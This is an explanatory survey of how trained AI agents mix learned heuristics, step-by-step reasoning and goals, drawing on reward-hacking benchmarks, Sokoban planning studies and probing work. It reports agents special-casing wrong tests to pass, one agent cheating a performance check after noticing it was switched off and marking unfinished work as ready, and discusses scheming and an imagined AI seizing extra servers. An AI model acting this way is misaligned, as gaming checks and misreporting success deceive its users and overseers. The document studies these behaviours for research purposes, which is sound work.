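# Explicit reasoning, higher-level goals and learned heuristics in trained AI agents

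## What reasoning, goals and heuristics are in a trained agent

A language-model agent is an AI system that reads a task description, writes text, and acts through some of that text, for instance by running commands on a computer. Some of its behaviour comes from quick responses learned in training, and some comes from step-by-step reasoning, which may serve a goal that extends over many tasks. Developers can observe an agent in only a limited number of situations before they release it. How it behaves in other situations depends on which of these produced the behaviour they observed.

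### How developers make an agent

The agent's core is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. First, the network predicts how pieces of text continue, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a legal brief or a forum argument equally well. Developers then fine-tune the model by repeating the procedure on examples of the behaviour they want. These often include long solutions with the intermediate thinking left in, from which the model learns to write a chain of thought, the text that precedes its answer or action. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the high-scoring attempts,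 a tendency known as selection pressure. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes learning as an optimisation problem, the search for a function that performs well on a training objective. This description doesn't specify how the function performs well.

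A training stage that teaches a model to reason can also change how it responds without reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests whether several open models, without letting them reason first, take "some" to mean "some but not all", as people usually do in conversation, or in the logician's sense, which allows "all". In the OLMo-3 family, the base model took the conversational reading in 75.6% of cases. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning cut that to 39.7%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied to the same base model, left it at 78.2%. In another family, Tülu-3, the drop came at a different stage, when the model learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

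### Four terms

Explicit reasoning means working out what to do in steps that the agent can revise, either in written text or in a search inside the network. A learned heuristic is a quick response to a kind of situation, which training strengthened because it worked. The agent applies it without working out the consequences. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess, where one program searches through a tree of possible moves, while a neural network proposes a move at once.

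Heuristics in language models are easiest to see when they give the wrong answer. *BrainBench* (2026) collects brainteasers in which the usual answer fails because of one detail. For example, it normally makes sense to walk to a nearby place, but someone going to a car wash needs to bring the car. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. They have learned that a car wash needs a car, but they still follow the dominant pattern.

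A higher-level goal is an outcome that an agent pursues across many situations and that can direct its reasoning and its choice of subgoals. Gaining the user's approval would be a higher-level goal if the agent pursued it in coding, in conversation and in new tasks, but getting one function to run is too local to count. An agent's values are whatever its choices favour across situations, including unfamiliar ones, whether or not it can state them. By this definition, an agent could have values without any higher-level goal. For example, an agent with a thousand separate heuristics that all favour cautious choices would value caution.

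### Written, slow and aimed at an outcome

Actual models mix the traits people tend to associate with reasoning (written, slow and aimed at an outcome) and with heuristics (unwritten, fast and triggered by a situation). Whether a process is written, how fast it is, and whether it is aimed at an outcome or triggered by a situation are three separate distinctions.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model a list of two to four small jobs to program in order, then looked for signs of the next job in the model's internal activity before it had written any code for that job. They focused on attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text. From the output of 122 heads, they could produce a fitting description of the next job about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time three tokens (word fragments)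 before the job's code began. When they copied that activity from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in roughly 87% of cases. The activity therefore specifies the operation but not how to implement it. However, the prompt had already listed the jobs, so the model was selecting the next step rather than inventing a plan.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that moved through a grid towards a goal square and wrote out its reasoning before acting. They trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the network's activity just before the writing started. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1%. Guessing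 is a weak baseline because a path across a grid tends to repeat moves, but some of the route seems to be present in the network before it writes the first word. Networks trained to play games provide stronger evidence of unwritten planning.

Speed also doesn't reliably separate heuristics from reasoning, because a quick response to a cue can set off a long stretch of reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models that learned from a mixture of straight-line solutions and solutions that double back to check themselves. For the same question, opening the answer with "Let" instead of "To" could change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning that followed. The choice between the two styles correlated more closely with irrelevant wording than with the structure of the problem. Habit can also determine the steps themselves, even when the reasoning is slow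 and written out step by step. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer applied, and found that reasoning models often ignored the change and worked through the familiar solution.

Arghal and colleagues put their grid agent in some mazes where a locked door blocked the way, and it fetched the key and opened the door every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Walking to the key is a step in a plan when there is a door to open, but without the door it looks like a reaction to keys. The researchers guess that the model's training linked keys with progress in games.

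### One wrong test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and to make all the tests pass. One test is wrong because it treats 7 as not prime. The agent adds a line that returns "not prime" for 7. Every test passes, and the run receives full reward.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told agents to put the specification first. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks in large codebases, but 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained ones. Getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend is called reward hacking, and newer models still do it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a finding by the evaluator METR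 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried it in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of coding tasks.

At least four things could have produced the line about 7. It could come from a learned heuristic of changing the code until a failing test passes. It could come from a wish to serve the user, who asked for every test to pass. ("Wish" is shorthand for a motivation, a part of the agent's processing that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result.) The agent might want a high score and try to pass the tests to get it. Or it might have a longer-term goal, such as gaining influence after its release, and score well because that helps. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the agent that wants a high score a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" and the agent with a longer-term goal a "schemer" if that goal is power.

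During training the four agents look alike. They part company when something changes:

| What produces the edit | The user adds that correctness matters more than the tests | A reviewer who knows that 7 is prime now sets the score | The agent is sure that nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of satisfying tests | Makes the edit | Makes the edit | Makes the edit |
| Wish to serve the user | Writes a correct function and reports the bad test | Does whatever it takes the user to want | Does whatever it takes the user to want |
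| Wish for a high score | Makes the edit as long as the tests set the score | Writes a correct function | Has no reason to make the edit |
| Long-term goal | Makes the edit as long as the score serves the goal | Writes a correct function | Pursues the goal directly if it can |

Real agents are harder to classify than the table suggests. On one set of altered tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose prompt with one that told it to stop and report any flawed test. With the same strict prompt, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. GPT-5's improvement looks as if it came from trying to serve the user, but GPT-5 may also have inferred from the strict wording what a grader would look for, or the wording could have triggered a different habit.

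The paper *why do models task game* varies the reward rule in the prime-number task with DeepSeek v4 Pro, which can read the script that computes its reward. An honest solution earns five sixths when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and zero when the reward is all or nothing. The agent wrote the false answer into its code more often under the all-or-nothing rule, even when the prompt forbade special-casing the tests. A habit of fixing failed tests should produce the false answer equally often under both rules, because the tests are identical. A wish to obey the user also fits the result badly. But the agent did not respond to differences in how much partial credit was on offer, which is odd if it is simply maximising its score.

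In two runs from the same work, one model marked its change as ready for what appear to be different reasons. The agent had to speed up a chart display and mark its change as ready only if it got the time below 150 milliseconds. In one run, it noted in its chain of thought that the automatic check was switched off, then met the limit by spoiling the chart's appearance. When the experimenters replayed the run from just before that decision with a notice that the check was back on, the cheating disappeared. In the other run, the timings were erratic and the agent convinced itself that it had probably succeeded. The same notice did not stop it from marking the change as ready, which it did in 73 of 96 replays without the notice and 55 of 57 with it. Only the first behaviour depends on whether anyone will check. Because these are replays of selected runs, they show that both patterns exist but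 give little evidence of how common either is. The first kind of cheating appeared in only 2 of 77 original attempts.

When several internal arrangements produce the same behaviour in training, the reward alone cannot determine which one the agent ends up with. In the prime-number task, for example, all four earn the same score. The outcome must also depend on what the base model already contained, which arrangement small adjustments reach first, how much computation the extra reasoning takes, or whether training ever includes a case where the four behave differently.

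### Is a goal a mechanism or a description?

Asking which goal an agent has assumes that there is a fact about the matter, which some philosophers and AI researchers doubt. People say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, and this description predicts its behaviour well, though no one supposes that it contains a wish. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended attributing goals as a stance an observer takes because it predicts behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that a real goal needs an internal representation that causes the behaviour.

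Behaviour alone leaves too many unknowns to establish what an agent wants and believes. An observer can take a dog's drives for granted, such as its drive for food, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain. In the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues decoded the agent's internal map and found that an average of 58% of its wrong moves were right for the map it seemed to have. An observer who saw only the moves would have attributed those errors to weak pursuit of the goal.

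Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that examining an agent's internals does not make an objective measure of goal-directedness possible. Their first difficulty is granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and no record of past runs can settle which. Similarly, the coding agent may be trying to pass these tests, to pass whatever tests there are, or to raise the number computed from them. They add that different networks can implement the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task each had learned. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because raw weights from separately trained networks are about the hardest place to look for a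 goal. The result leaves open whether a goal can be read from the activity of a single network as it runs.

In that setting, Sen Sharma and colleagues had some success in finding a state that exists before the action, allows different means, and lasts until the job is done. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time, so the state causally affects what the model does. The network rereads the goal from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works on what remains; it does not seem to hold the goal continuously. The researchers conclude that this meets Fodor's conditions for a goal, though it would not meet a definition that requires one continuously held state. The result also gives some support to Rajcic and Søgaard's view that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent.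 Because these are subgoals that last a few lines and that the user wrote down, the result is not evidence of a lasting goal that the agent brings to every task.

Carlsmith's distinction between "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness makes the dispute less sharp. In a clean agent, the goal is separate from a general engine for pursuing goals, so training could replace the goal and leave the engine alone. A messy agent has a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires that together push towards some outcome. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in the middle, and that advanced AIs may be too. A messy agent can still be predictable in terms of goals over some range of situations.

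Some claims about trained agents hold on either view. The prediction that an agent will stop special-casing the tests when a reviewer starts to look is useful whatever is going on inside the agent. Values, as defined above, concern what an agent's choices favour, so an agent can have them on Dennett's terms. Dennett could even accept a version of the central question: which of the descriptions that fit the agent's behaviour in training will still fit afterwards?

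Other claims are true only if the agent contains a particular mechanism. Scheming is the clearest example, since as Carlsmith notes it requires the agent to behave well because it has calculated that doing so will bring it power later. An agent that makes no such calculation is not a schemer, even if the word summarises its record well. The claim that explicit reasoning overrode a heuristic likewise requires two processes, one of which replaced the other's output. The idea that training could change an agent's goal while leaving its abilities intact presupposes something close to the clean arrangement. And if goals are mechanisms, an agent that reasons about its own goals can be right or wrong about them, whereas on the other view it is one more observer trying out a description.

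## Why training produces both heuristics and planning

The four arrangements that could produce the line about 7 earn the same reward, so reward alone doesn't determine how much an agent relies on stored responses and how much it works out on the spot. The balance also depends partly on time and network capacity. Working out a response takes time at every decision, while using a stored one takes almost none. But stored responses take up capacity in the network and only help in situations like those they came from. An agent that meets both common and unusual situations will usually do best with a mix of the two.

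### Searching now and storing past results

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. In direct optimisation, an agent meets a situation and searches there and then for the action that scores best by some measure. In amortised optimisation, a network learns from many solved examples a function that goes straight from a situation to an answer. The examples are expensive to produce, but afterwards each new answer costs only one pass through the network. (To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses.)

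Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $U$ for the measure. A direct optimiser computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s, a)$$

afresh for every $s$. With an amortised optimiser, the work happened earlier, when training adjusted the network's parameters $\phi$ until its output $\pi_\phi(s_i)$ came close to a good answer in each training case $s_i$. To act, the network just computes $\pi_\phi(s)$, and $U$ plays no part. Learned heuristics are amortised in this sense, and planning is the clearest case of direct optimisation.

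With extra computing power, a planner can search deeper and get closer to the best action by its own measure, which may be unlike anything it has done before. An amortised network uses the extra power for further training, which brings it closer to the best summary of the solutions it learned from. Millidge therefore expects amortised agents to stay near their past behaviour in new situations, which would make them easier to predict.

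Actual systems tend to combine heuristics and planning. People act on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and plan when a task is new and they have energy to spare. Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a hybrid too, relying mostly on amortisation, and regards chain of thought as a basic form of direct optimisation. The model produces each word in an amortised pass through the network, but over many words it can generate an approach, detect a fault in it and try another.

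### What search adds in Go

AlphaGo Zero makes it possible to measure the two parts separately. DeepMind (2017) announced the program, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure that the programmers wrote by hand then builds a tree of possible continuations. It mostly explores moves that the network rates as likely or that have looked good so far, and it uses the network's estimate instead of playing each line to the end.

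In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with and without its search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played the move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning, so with a gap of 2,130 points the network alone would almost never beat the version with search. The network had still learned a lot, since its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

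The network acquired this knowledge by imitating its own search. In each position, the search produces a set of move probabilities $\pi$, usually better than the probabilities $p$ that the network proposed. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{T} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted winner $v$ and the actual winner $z$. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third penalises large parameters. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which finds better moves for the network to imitate. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 40 days and 29 million games.

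AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that heuristics and search make each other stronger. It provides little evidence about whether training alone would produce search, because the programmers supplied the search procedure along with the rules of the game.

### Time, variety, room and prediction

The time an agent has for each decision most directly affects whether training produces heuristics or planning. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push training towards heuristics computed in advance (*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019). Some researchers argue on similar grounds that training is less likely to produce schemers, which need extra reasoning to reach the same behaviour. Time per decision limits an agent less if it has memory, because it can save intermediate results and spread a computation over several steps. Each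 pass of a language model goes through a fixed number of layers, and Millidge thinks this makes powerful search within one pass difficult. A chain of thought gives the model more passes, and later passes can build on what earlier ones wrote.

Variety in the situations an agent faces, by contrast, favours planning. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, but no network could store an answer for every position in chess or Go. Stored answers are also useless in a situation unlike any the agent has met, whereas a planner can start working on the new problem right away.

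A network's limited capacity can also favour planning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes a long description, but a general procedure for solving mazes is fairly short. With strong enough pressure for short descriptions, training might find the general procedure even if it used only one maze. They are less sure that real training exerts this kind of pressure. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but a function that is simple for a network may not be short as a computer program. A program can repeat a step with a loop, while a network that runs its layers only once needs a separate layer for each repetition.

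Planning also depends on how well the agent can predict the results of its actions. In Go, the whole board is visible and each move has a predictable result. Millidge notes that planning does much worse when there are a great many possible actions, when chance plays a part, or when some of the situation is hidden. A coding agent can run a test and see the result, but it may have little idea how a maintainer will react to its change. Heuristics don't require such predictions, because training strengthens them when they work, regardless of why they work.

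### When a planner becomes cheaper than a set of rules

An illustration with invented numbers shows how these pressures trade off. Suppose an agent meets $K$ kinds of situation. It could store a rule of size $m$ for each kind, which takes up $Km$ in total, and using a rule takes no time. Or it could store one planner of size $M$ that handles every kind but takes time $c$ per decision. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that training gives to time relative to size. The planner is cheaper when

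$$Km > M + \lambda c, \quad \text{or} \quad K > \frac{M + \lambda c}{m}.$$

With $m = 10$, $M = 2{,}000$, $c = 100$ and no penalty for time ($\lambda = 0$), the planner has a lower total penalty than the heuristics when there are more than 200 kinds of situation. Time pressure raises that threshold to 300 when $\lambda = 10$ and to 500 when $\lambda = 30$. If mistakes from bad predictions add 2,000 to the planner's total, the threshold at $\lambda = 30$ rises from 500 to 700.

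The agent can also combine rules with planning. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation, $\lambda = 30$, and the planner makes no mistakes. The total penalty is 10,000 for rules alone and 5,000 for the planner alone. But if 20 of the kinds make up half of all decisions, the agent can store rules for those 20 and plan for the rest. The penalty is then 3,700: 2,000 for the planner, 200 for the rules and 1,500 for planning half the time. In general, a rule is worth adding when its kind of situation accounts for more than $m/(\lambda c)$ of decisions, which here is one in 300. Such an agent would follow learned rules in common situations and plan in rare ones, so a developer who tested it only on common situations would never see it plan.

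The arithmetic in the illustration favors the planner in one respect, because it counts each kind of situation separately, though a single stored rule may cover many. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models that learned from mixtures of simple prediction tasks and developed two sorts of predictor. One predicts as if the training tasks were the only ones possible, while the other allows for the whole family of tasks from which they were drawn. The second can handle a new task in the family without planning. The comparison therefore depends on how many different rules the agent needs, which may be far fewer than the number of situations it meets.

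### The argument that varied tasks favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about where the effort of finding good actions should go. Training can put effort into tuning the agent's responses in advance, or it can build an agent that makes the effort itself in each situation. They measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend and the environment contains $N$ different tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building an agent that can do $x$ bits of search per task costs training $f(x)$ bits. What remains has to be divided among the $N$ tasks, but the agent can apply all of its own search to whichever task is in front of it. The best amount of search is therefore

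$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, so search is worth adding until one more bit of it would take training $N$ bits to build. A bit of search that takes 50 bits to build is worth adding with a thousand tasks but not with ten. If each further bit of search is harder to build than the last, the best amount of search grows with the number of tasks, up to the limit of what training can supply.

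They call this a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that every task needs a completely different policy. Real tasks overlap. A coding agent can use the habit of reading the error message first in thousands of projects, and tuning that habit improves its work in all of them.

A planner may also be hard for training to reach, even where it would be the best solution. Training makes small adjustments and keeps those that help, but a partly formed planner may perform no better than none. Heuristics can improve a little at a time, so they are likely to come first, and a planner will appear only if performance keeps roughly improving along some path to it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system which learns to predict people may have to model how people pursue their aims, and could then use the same machinery for its own planning. This may give language models an easier route to planning,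 because they start out by predicting text that people wrote, much of it while working something out.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside the network. The paper gives no clear example from ordinary training and treats such systems as mainly a matter for the future.

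### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state between moves. It has no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game, and was trained only with a reward that included 10 points for finishing, 1 for each box placed on a target and a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

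Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple decoders on the network's activity. For each square, the decoders predicted which way the agent would next step onto it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

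To test whether these routes guided the agent, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as chosen. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent solved the level by the long walking route in 90% to 99% of cases, and by the long pushing route in 56% to 81%. Alterations of similar strength in random directions succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing. The random results varied widely between attempts, but the gap is too large to be explained by general disturbance. The researchers also mention 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not examine planning more widely.

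Those levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used hard levels from a standard collection, and their decoder predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Unlike a stored list of moves, the network seemed to resist changes that would leave a box stuck, and it usually went back to a better plan when they stopped interfering.

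Training evidently also taught the same network to take extra time to plan, even though every step reduced its reward. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six free steps to compute before it had to move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, and the share of levels it solved rose by 4.7%. Over long training, the benefit of extra time held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers guess that the network was developing better heuristics for when to spend time planning.

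At that stage they doubted, with low confidence, that the network was searching in the full sense of comparing several plans by value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe the mechanism in more detail, and it looks more like search. They found 59 components of the network's state that directly record future moves. When they erased what these components had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other components, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 chosen at random from the 59.

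The network builds a plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative signal, which travels back along the route and erases it so an alternative can replace it. When two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

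The network revises its plan before it acts, so this counts as explicit reasoning. Yet every part of this process is a simple local rule, such as "carry on in the same direction unless something is in the way". Heuristics can together amount to a planner when each one works on the results of the others, so finding heuristics all through a network doesn't rule out planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real mesa-optimiser whose internal measure for choosing routes differs from its reward. The reward penalises every step, but the strength of a route inside the network does not depend on its length. The network usually chooses shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it means that a network can plan well towards something other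 than its reward, even in a game with one simple aim.

### Does enough variety lead to a single goal?

Planning requires a goal. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay on an online AI safety forum, takes the argument from variety much further than Hubinger and colleagues did. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose entire machinery serves one fixed goal. The essay grants that heuristics are often faster and just as good in familiar surroundings. But it argues that any set of heuristics must in some situation diverge from what training rewards. If the environments are varied enough, training will eventually include such a situation and correct the agent there. Only an explicit representation of the rewarded outcome, together with a drive to pursue it, would survive every correction.

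The essay then argues that the agent would come to pursue only one goal. In some training environments, the agent has barely enough resources to succeed, so pursuing any other interest would reduce its reward. Training would weaken those other interests until none were left. The essay doesn't predict that this process will finish, and says that real agents may stop halfway, as humans have.

A critic commenting on the essay objects that it treats how an agent is organised and what it aims at as one question. An agent with a quite different goal could perform equally well in training if it understood what training rewarded, so performance alone can't show that the agent has the rewarded goal. The critic also points out that an agent's own behaviour determines which corrections it gets. In one boat-racing game, the agent happened to score points by going in circles. The points reinforced the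 circling, which kept the agent from finishing the race, so it rarely got rewarded for finishing. More varied environments help little if the agent never tries the behaviour that training would reward in them.

The essay defends its account of how the agent is organised by arguing that, in a varied enough world, an agent couldn't hold all the heuristics it needed. It would need a generator of new ones, which would have to stand above the heuristics and overrule them. The essay leaves open whether this generator would be a fixed wrapper or emerge from the heuristics together. The critic asks why the heuristics couldn't call on the generator when they need it, store its output and carry on as before.

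The critic's suggestion is plausible, because the case for a planner rests on reuse. A planner earns its place by serving many tasks, and it serves even more of them if it accepts whatever goal the situation calls for, such as fixing a test now and drafting an apology later. Variety therefore supports a general planner at least as well as it supports a single permanent goal. To get to the single goal, one has to add that all the training tasks reward recognisably the same thing and leave no slack for anything else. (An agent might also get there by reflecting on its heuristics and compiling them into one goal, which is a different route from selection by training.)

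*Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two AI safety researchers, discusses whether an agent's planning would itself be general. One of them, Matt, imagines an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. It knows how to break into a server and take over more processors for its experiments, but it never considers doing this when it plans, because it learned to build plans out of the kinds of strategies researchers use. An agent may therefore not use everything it knows when planning. It might also plan in some domains and not others, such as by choosing chess moves through search but repeating jokes it has heard. Matt also doubts that greater ability requires more search, since a chess program with better stored estimates of how good positions are plays better even if it searches the same way.

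The other participant answers that research constantly presents obstacles nobody has met before. An agent that can deal with them must have learned very general patterns, such as noticing what it lacks, looking for places to get it, and trying another if the first fails. Finding more processors uses these same patterns. A truly new project would contain at least ten steps further from the training data than taking over the server, so an agent able to do the project should also be able to think of taking over the server. The same participant admits that this kind of distance has no precise definition. Matt has no immediate refutation, but later objects that whether a network learns such general patterns depends heavily on how it works. Some language models could name a celebrity's mother but could not name the celebrity when given the mother's name, so a step that looks tiny to a person can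 be hard for a network.

The reply about obstacles is persuasive for new work, but less so for work that mostly recombines familiar methods. Neither participant offers a measurement, but the Sokoban network provides a small one. It trained only on 10-by-10 grids. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted its output to larger grids, it solved simple zigzag corridors up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it had to think. Its planning procedure was general in form but worked only up to distances somewhat longer than those in training. When the later study strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level.

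## How heuristics steer explicit reasoning

The Sokoban network builds its plans from simple local rules, and a language model that reasons in writing does something similar. Its policy produces every word of the reasoning and every action, and when a run earns a high reward, training strengthens both the actions and the reasoning that led to them. The model therefore learns habits of reasoning, including what to write first when a test fails and what to treat as a finished solution, and it has no separate reasoner to check these habits.

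Let $s$ be the situation, $r$ the reasoning the model writes and $a$ the action it takes. The probability of an action is a sum over all the lines of reasoning the model might write:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, r).$$

Habits can affect either factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent whose tests wrongly treat 7 as not prime begins 90% of runs by asking how to make the failing test pass, and 10% by asking whether the test is right. It adds the special case for 7 in 80% of runs with the first opening and 5% with the second, or 72.5% overall. If training had made the two openings equally common, the total would be 42.5%. Both versions of the agent reason their way to the action in every run, and their reasoning after a given opening is the same, so the difference of 30 percentage points in how often they cheat comes from how often they use each opening.

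### Goals, options, judgement and stopping

Learned heuristics can influence an agent's explicit reasoning at four points: when a goal comes to mind, when the agent thinks of options, when it judges them, and when it stops thinking.

When the coding agent sees a failing test, the goal of making it pass may come up automatically, before any explicit reasoning, because pursuing that goal has worked in thousands of earlier tasks. The agent can then reason ingeniously about how to reach that goal, even in a codebase it has never seen, without having considered whether it was the right goal.

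Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, argue that people often select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Planning through every possible future takes far too much computation in a task of realistic size, so selecting the goal by habit saves effort, while planning keeps the person flexible about how to reach it. Someone with a habit of exercising, for example, will find another route to the gym when the usual road is closed. Cushman and Morris formalised this as a reinforcement learning system and found that people used it spontaneously in an experiment with a sequence of choices. Cushman (2013), in *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, gives another example, in which he sits down to write a manuscript, thinks of ice cream, and is on his way out of the door before he realises it.

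This makes it harder to infer a higher-level goal from clever behaviour. If the goal of passing a test comes up only when the coding agent sees a failing one, the agent has a habit that triggers planning, and it may show no interest in tests, scores or anything similar elsewhere. An observer who watches it get round one obstacle after another might still conclude that it cares about passing tests in general.

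Habit can also limit which options an agent considers. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) found in eight experiments, some on food choice, that an option's general value to a person mostly determined whether it came to mind, while its value for the task at hand guided the final choice. Options that were usually good kept coming to mind even when the task ruled them out. The coding agent might likewise think of rewriting the function, special-casing 7 and editing the test, but never of telling the user that the test is wrong, even though it might have preferred that option if it had thought of it. The instruction to report flawed tests, which nearly ended GPT-5's cheating in the study by Zhong and colleagues, may have worked partly by making the model consider that option.

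Next the agent has to judge its options, and it rarely has time to work out all the consequences of each. AlphaGo Zero's search can't do this either, so it relies on the network's quick estimate of who is winning. A coding agent may have learned to treat passing tests as a sign of good work. It would then see the special case for 7 as a solution and a report that the test is wrong as a failure to finish. More thinking won't correct this if every step relies on the same heuristic.

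Finally, an agent needs a simple rule for when to stop thinking. It can't decide this by thinking at length, because it would then have to decide how long to think about that. A natural rule for a coding agent is to stop when the tests pass, but the agent then rechecks its work only when a test fails. It will keep changing a correct function that fails a wrong test until the function is broken, and it will never look again at a wrong function that passes.

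### A decision that is visible before the reasoning

If a habit determines what the agent will do, there should be signs of the decision in the network before the reasoning begins. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or respond without one. The researchers trained a probe, a decoder like those in the Sokoban studies, to predict this decision from the network's activity just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning.

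They measured how well the probe ranked cases that ended in a tool call above cases that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. Probes did much worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. In over 80% of cases, the probe read the same decision before the reasoning as at the end. The remaining cases must include some errors by the early probe and may include some real changes in the model's decision, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

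To test whether this early activity affects the decision, the researchers averaged it over cases that ended in a tool call ($\mu_+$) and over cases that did not ($\mu_-$). They then added a multiple of the difference to the network's activity $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. With the strongest push they tried, the following shares of decisions flipped, out of 100 cases each:

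| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a tool | Pushed towards a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

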